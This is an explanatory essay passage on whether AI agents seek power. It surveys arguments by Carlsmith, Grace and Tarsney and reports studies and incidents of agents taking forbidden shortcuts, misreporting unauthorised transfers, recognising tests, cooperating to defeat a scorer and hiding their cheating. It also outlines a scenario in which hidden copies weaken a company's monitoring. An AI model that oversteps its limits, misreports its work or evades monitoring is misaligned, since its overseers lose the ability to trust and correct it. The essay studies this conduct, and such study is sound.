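| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
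| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

This is a chain of ifs like Winfield's, but the probabilities are conditional, so they can validly be multiplied. They are still guesses, and Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

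### Grace's objection

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace reduced the usual argument to three premises and looked for weaknesses in them. The premises are that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and that such systems could take control of the future. Many of her doubts concern what "goal-directed" means.

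The argument works best for a perfectly coherent agent, one that ranks outcomes consistently and always acts on the ranking. Incoherent preferences can lead to losses. Suppose a trading program prefers a pear to an apple, a banana to a pear and an apple to a banana, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, after three swaps it has an apple again and has lost three cents. Losses like this may lead a system, or the people who build it, to remove the inconsistency. A coherent agent behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity, called its utility, and for many such quantities more control over the world always helps.

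Grace replied that no real system is like this, because perfect maximisation takes too much computation. She described a spectrum from an ordinary thermostat to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Useful systems might stay well short of that extreme. For example, a large collection of if-then rules could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a new way to do it. Employers often prefer workers who follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success by unpredictable means, so the market may not reward extreme goal-directedness.

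A system does not necessarily become more coherent by correcting itself. Grace imagined one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular.

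She also wrote that "long term goals are needed for danger", because someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend time saving up for better chess lessons. Power usually takes time to acquire. Suppose an agent can either produce one unit a day, or spend 30 days gathering resources and then produce three units a day. Both plans will have produced 45 units by day 45, so gathering resources is better only if the agent cares about what happens after that.

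Having a long-term goal in this sense is different from being able to do long tasks. METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete don't show whether the model has any goal beyond the task.

Grace described what the world might look like if each objection were right, and some of these descriptions have aged badly. In one, demand was mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, and few systems tried to bring about a result. Companies now rush to build and sell agents. In another, AI systems pursued ordinary aims, such as making Walmart profitable, and rarely did anything shocking, but the attack on Hugging Face was shocking. She also expected these systems to show no desire to take over the universe for the sake of their aims, and that still fits the agents people have studied.

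### Does every goal lead to power?

Grace accepted that a perfect maximiser would often want to control everything. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney investigates how much of this can be proved. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events, gives every final outcome a value between 0 and 1, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Since nobody knows the agent's goals, he treats the values as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Power counts as a convergent goal if most agents generated this way would choose it.

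In simple cases, most agents with randomly chosen goals would take the path that leaves them more options. Suppose one path leads to a single outcome and another to a free choice among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, nine in ten agents will take the second path.

However, Tarsney proves that in many situations nobody can rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two offers:

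- a guaranteed choice between two particular outcomes
- a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of choosing freely among all ten, and a 40 per cent chance of getting one at random

If each agent wants only one particular outcome, eight in ten will prefer the gamble, because the guaranteed choice doesn't include the outcome they want. If each agent wants only to avoid one particular outcome, all of them will prefer the guaranteed choice, which always lets them avoid it, while the gamble has a 4 per cent chance of producing it. So neither offer gives more power in a sense that would help us predict what an unknown agent will do. A guaranteed choice among all ten outcomes would be at least as good as either offer for every agent. Tarsney therefore concludes that the theory predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It predicts least about agents like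 today's, which can hope to gain only a little more power than they have.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that an agent with many goals may not pursue power just because power would serve one of them. Thorstad raises the same objection about shutdown.

Carlsmith conceded part of this in a 2025 essay, writing that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some earlier work. He added further conditions. An agent must be consistent enough to carry out a plan without abandoning it for other priorities. It must care about results in the world, over a long enough period for power to be worth having. Seeking power must also look better to the agent than its best alternative.

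The last condition makes a large difference. Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and its ordinary work at 90. Attempting a takeover then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If the agent also dislikes the lying and violence involved, and this lowers the value of any attempt by 5, the chance must be above 95 per cent. But if it values its ordinary work at only 10 and has no such dislike, a chance above 10 per cent is enough.

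Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions about planning and motivation, but he finds the one about time harder to judge. He is less sure that the incentives would favour a takeover, even for superintelligent agents, unless they could take over very easily and by many different methods. They could then expect to succeed while avoiding any method they disliked. People can therefore reduce the danger by changing what agents want, what they can do, or both.

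### Shortcuts at work

Researchers have begun to test how often agents do what these theories predict. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks that an office might give a remote assistant. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could cut back the service and request more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program checked what the agent had changed, so the result didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent's motives.

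Each model did eight versions of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Standard: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Standard, with monitoring | 2.9% |
| Standard, with vague rules | 6.7% |
| Standard, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Standard, with critical and existential stakes | 1.4% |
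| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Agents took a permitted shortcut far more often when it was useful, which is good evidence that they were planning towards a goal. Raising the stakes made almost no difference, but blocking the official route increased the rate about ninefold. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed, the agent had tried the official route first. When a budget request failed, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

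The rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of runs and together accounted for two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Some agents misreported what they had done, including one that called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. The tasks were short and the agents had no lasting memory, so a long-term plan would have had little chance to appear.

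METR found that agents at four AI companies often deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

Current agents clearly meet the planning condition on Carlsmith's list. They also have a good deal of strategic awareness, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for credentials and infrastructure that their group could use later. Advanced capability is harder to judge. Models now do mathematics at or above the level of the best humans, but METR found them much weaker at strategic judgement and anticipating opponents, which matter more in a struggle for power.

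### Consistent failures and erratic ones

A model that fails in the same way every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one that fails differently each time is more like a faulty machine. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in early 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same problem repeatedly and divided their errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. If the correct answer is A, a model that always answers B has only bias, while a model whose wrong answers are scattered over B, C and D has a lot of variance.

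Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error was random. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and in several settings they were less so. The researchers suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This partly supports Grace. Many of the problems had a right answer, and a model can answer chemistry questions erratically while reliably trying to please whoever is grading them. Højmark and colleagues found that reliable tendency in o3. The Hugging Face attack was also chaotic in its details but quite consistent in its aim of getting past the scorer.

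### Knowing that it is a test

An agent that knows it is being tested has some strategic awareness, which makes every other measurement harder to trust. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the people in the study. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit.

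*Instrumental Choices* used realistic files and plain instructions partly to avoid this problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about being tested in only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts, or 0.65 per cent. Ten of those 11 agents didn't take the shortcut. The other, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the shortcut despite suspecting a test.

The figures are not comparable, because Needham and colleagues asked models for a judgement, while the other researchers counted what models mentioned unprompted. A model may suspect a test and not mention it, so 0.65 per cent is a minimum. The transcripts therefore can't show whether the zero rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 mean that the models are well behaved or that they recognise tests and behave well during them.

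### Apes and anecdotes

Some of the sharpest criticism of this research has come from inside the field. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or she might have been signing about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded from videotapes in 1979 that Nim had mostly been copying his trainers.

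Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming risked the same mistakes: attributing human traits too readily, relying on striking anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what counts as scheming. Much of the evidence also came from scenarios in which researchers had given the model a motive and an opportunity to scheme, as in the test behind Hinton's story about the chatbot that copied itself.

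Better experiments can answer some of this criticism. *Instrumental Choices* compares versions of a task that differ in only one respect, which the ape researchers too often failed to do. It also cites a 2026 study whose results favour the critics. Mia Hopman and colleagues looked for scheming in realistic settings and found low rates, which rose sharply when the instructions encouraged the model to act independently.

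Another reply is that incidents have now happened without anyone staging them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen cases come from METR's capability tests and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

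Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major incidents in which agents escaped containment and did things nobody had authorised. In one, during a security test at the AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. One agent created an account that looked the same as the administrator's by replacing a Latin "e" with the nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Moody still dislikes the word "rogue" because it treats software as if it were a person and distracts from other issues.

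These incidents address the objection that the evidence was staged, but not the objection that it is anecdotal. METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests, used an AI to search for the public ones, and had another AI grade their severity. The incidents refute the claim that agents deceive people only in contrived scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence of scheming in the full sense, which requires a lasting goal.

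### Cotra's judgement

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to" a full AI takeover. She stressed that this was a personal view.

In an addition to the essay two days later, she explained what she thought had changed. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted many of them, and they worked hard to hide their cheating. Her "more than 50%" was a measure of how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability.

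One of these projects, which Cotra describes in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, shows what she meant about ambition. Agents with impossible tasks rewrote the programs they were supposed to break into so that the tasks became possible, and placed the altered copies where the test system might load them. An agent had to crash its own target to make the system reload, and if the trick failed, the agent could never complete its task. The investigators saw no agent succeed by 13 July, but Cotra understands from OpenAI's report that on 19 July agents running on a different model found the old messages, continued the work and got the altered programs loaded.

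According to Cotra, two things were missing: the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, since they were worried about an automated scorer, and they weren't pursuing long-term goals. She thinks another jump of the same size could motivate agents to set up and maintain a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The group could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work. If governments and armies had come to depend on the same systems, the group might eventually seize power by force.

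Cotra's judgement conflicts less with METR's finding than it seems to. METR was describing agents from early 2026, before the attack, and even the July agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain long-term power. Cotra claims that their behaviour was moving quickly towards seeking such power.

The word "halfway" is the weak point, because there is no agreed scale for the distance to a takeover and the second half may be much harder than the first. Hiding from people who are looking is harder than confusing a scorer that turned out not to be checking. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. But the disguised commands she and her colleagues found were small tests and fairly obvious, so there is little direct evidence of how well the agents would have hidden from investigators.

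### What a takeover may still require

Long-term goals were not necessary for a serious unauthorised act. The July agents broke into another company's servers for the sake of a test that would be over within days. Perfect coherence wasn't necessary either, since the agents got in one another's way, changed their minds and sometimes gave up their own chances for the group. Grace was right that real systems would be only roughly goal-directed, but that was enough for these agents to carry out the break-in.

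Planning and some strategic awareness are more plausible as necessary conditions. A program like Morris's can spread without either, but the July agents probably could not have found new ways into computers without a plan and some idea of what stolen credentials are for.

A catastrophic loss of control would probably also require an effort that lasts for months and continues after people begin to resist. Grace and Carlsmith looked for the source of such an effort in the goals of individual agents. The project to replace the target programs suggests another source, because it continued for over a week without any agent having to care about anything beyond its own run. Messages on the board preserved the plan, and training had given successive models similar habits. So loss of control may require a lasting effort without requiring any individual agent to have a long-term goal.

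Carlsmith's condition about incentives also still stands. Agents have little reason to attempt a takeover if they are fairly satisfied with ordinary work or expect the attempt to fail. Companies can influence both, but they will find it harder to check whether they have succeeded, because most tests so far last hours, and an agent that recognises a test may behave well until it ends.
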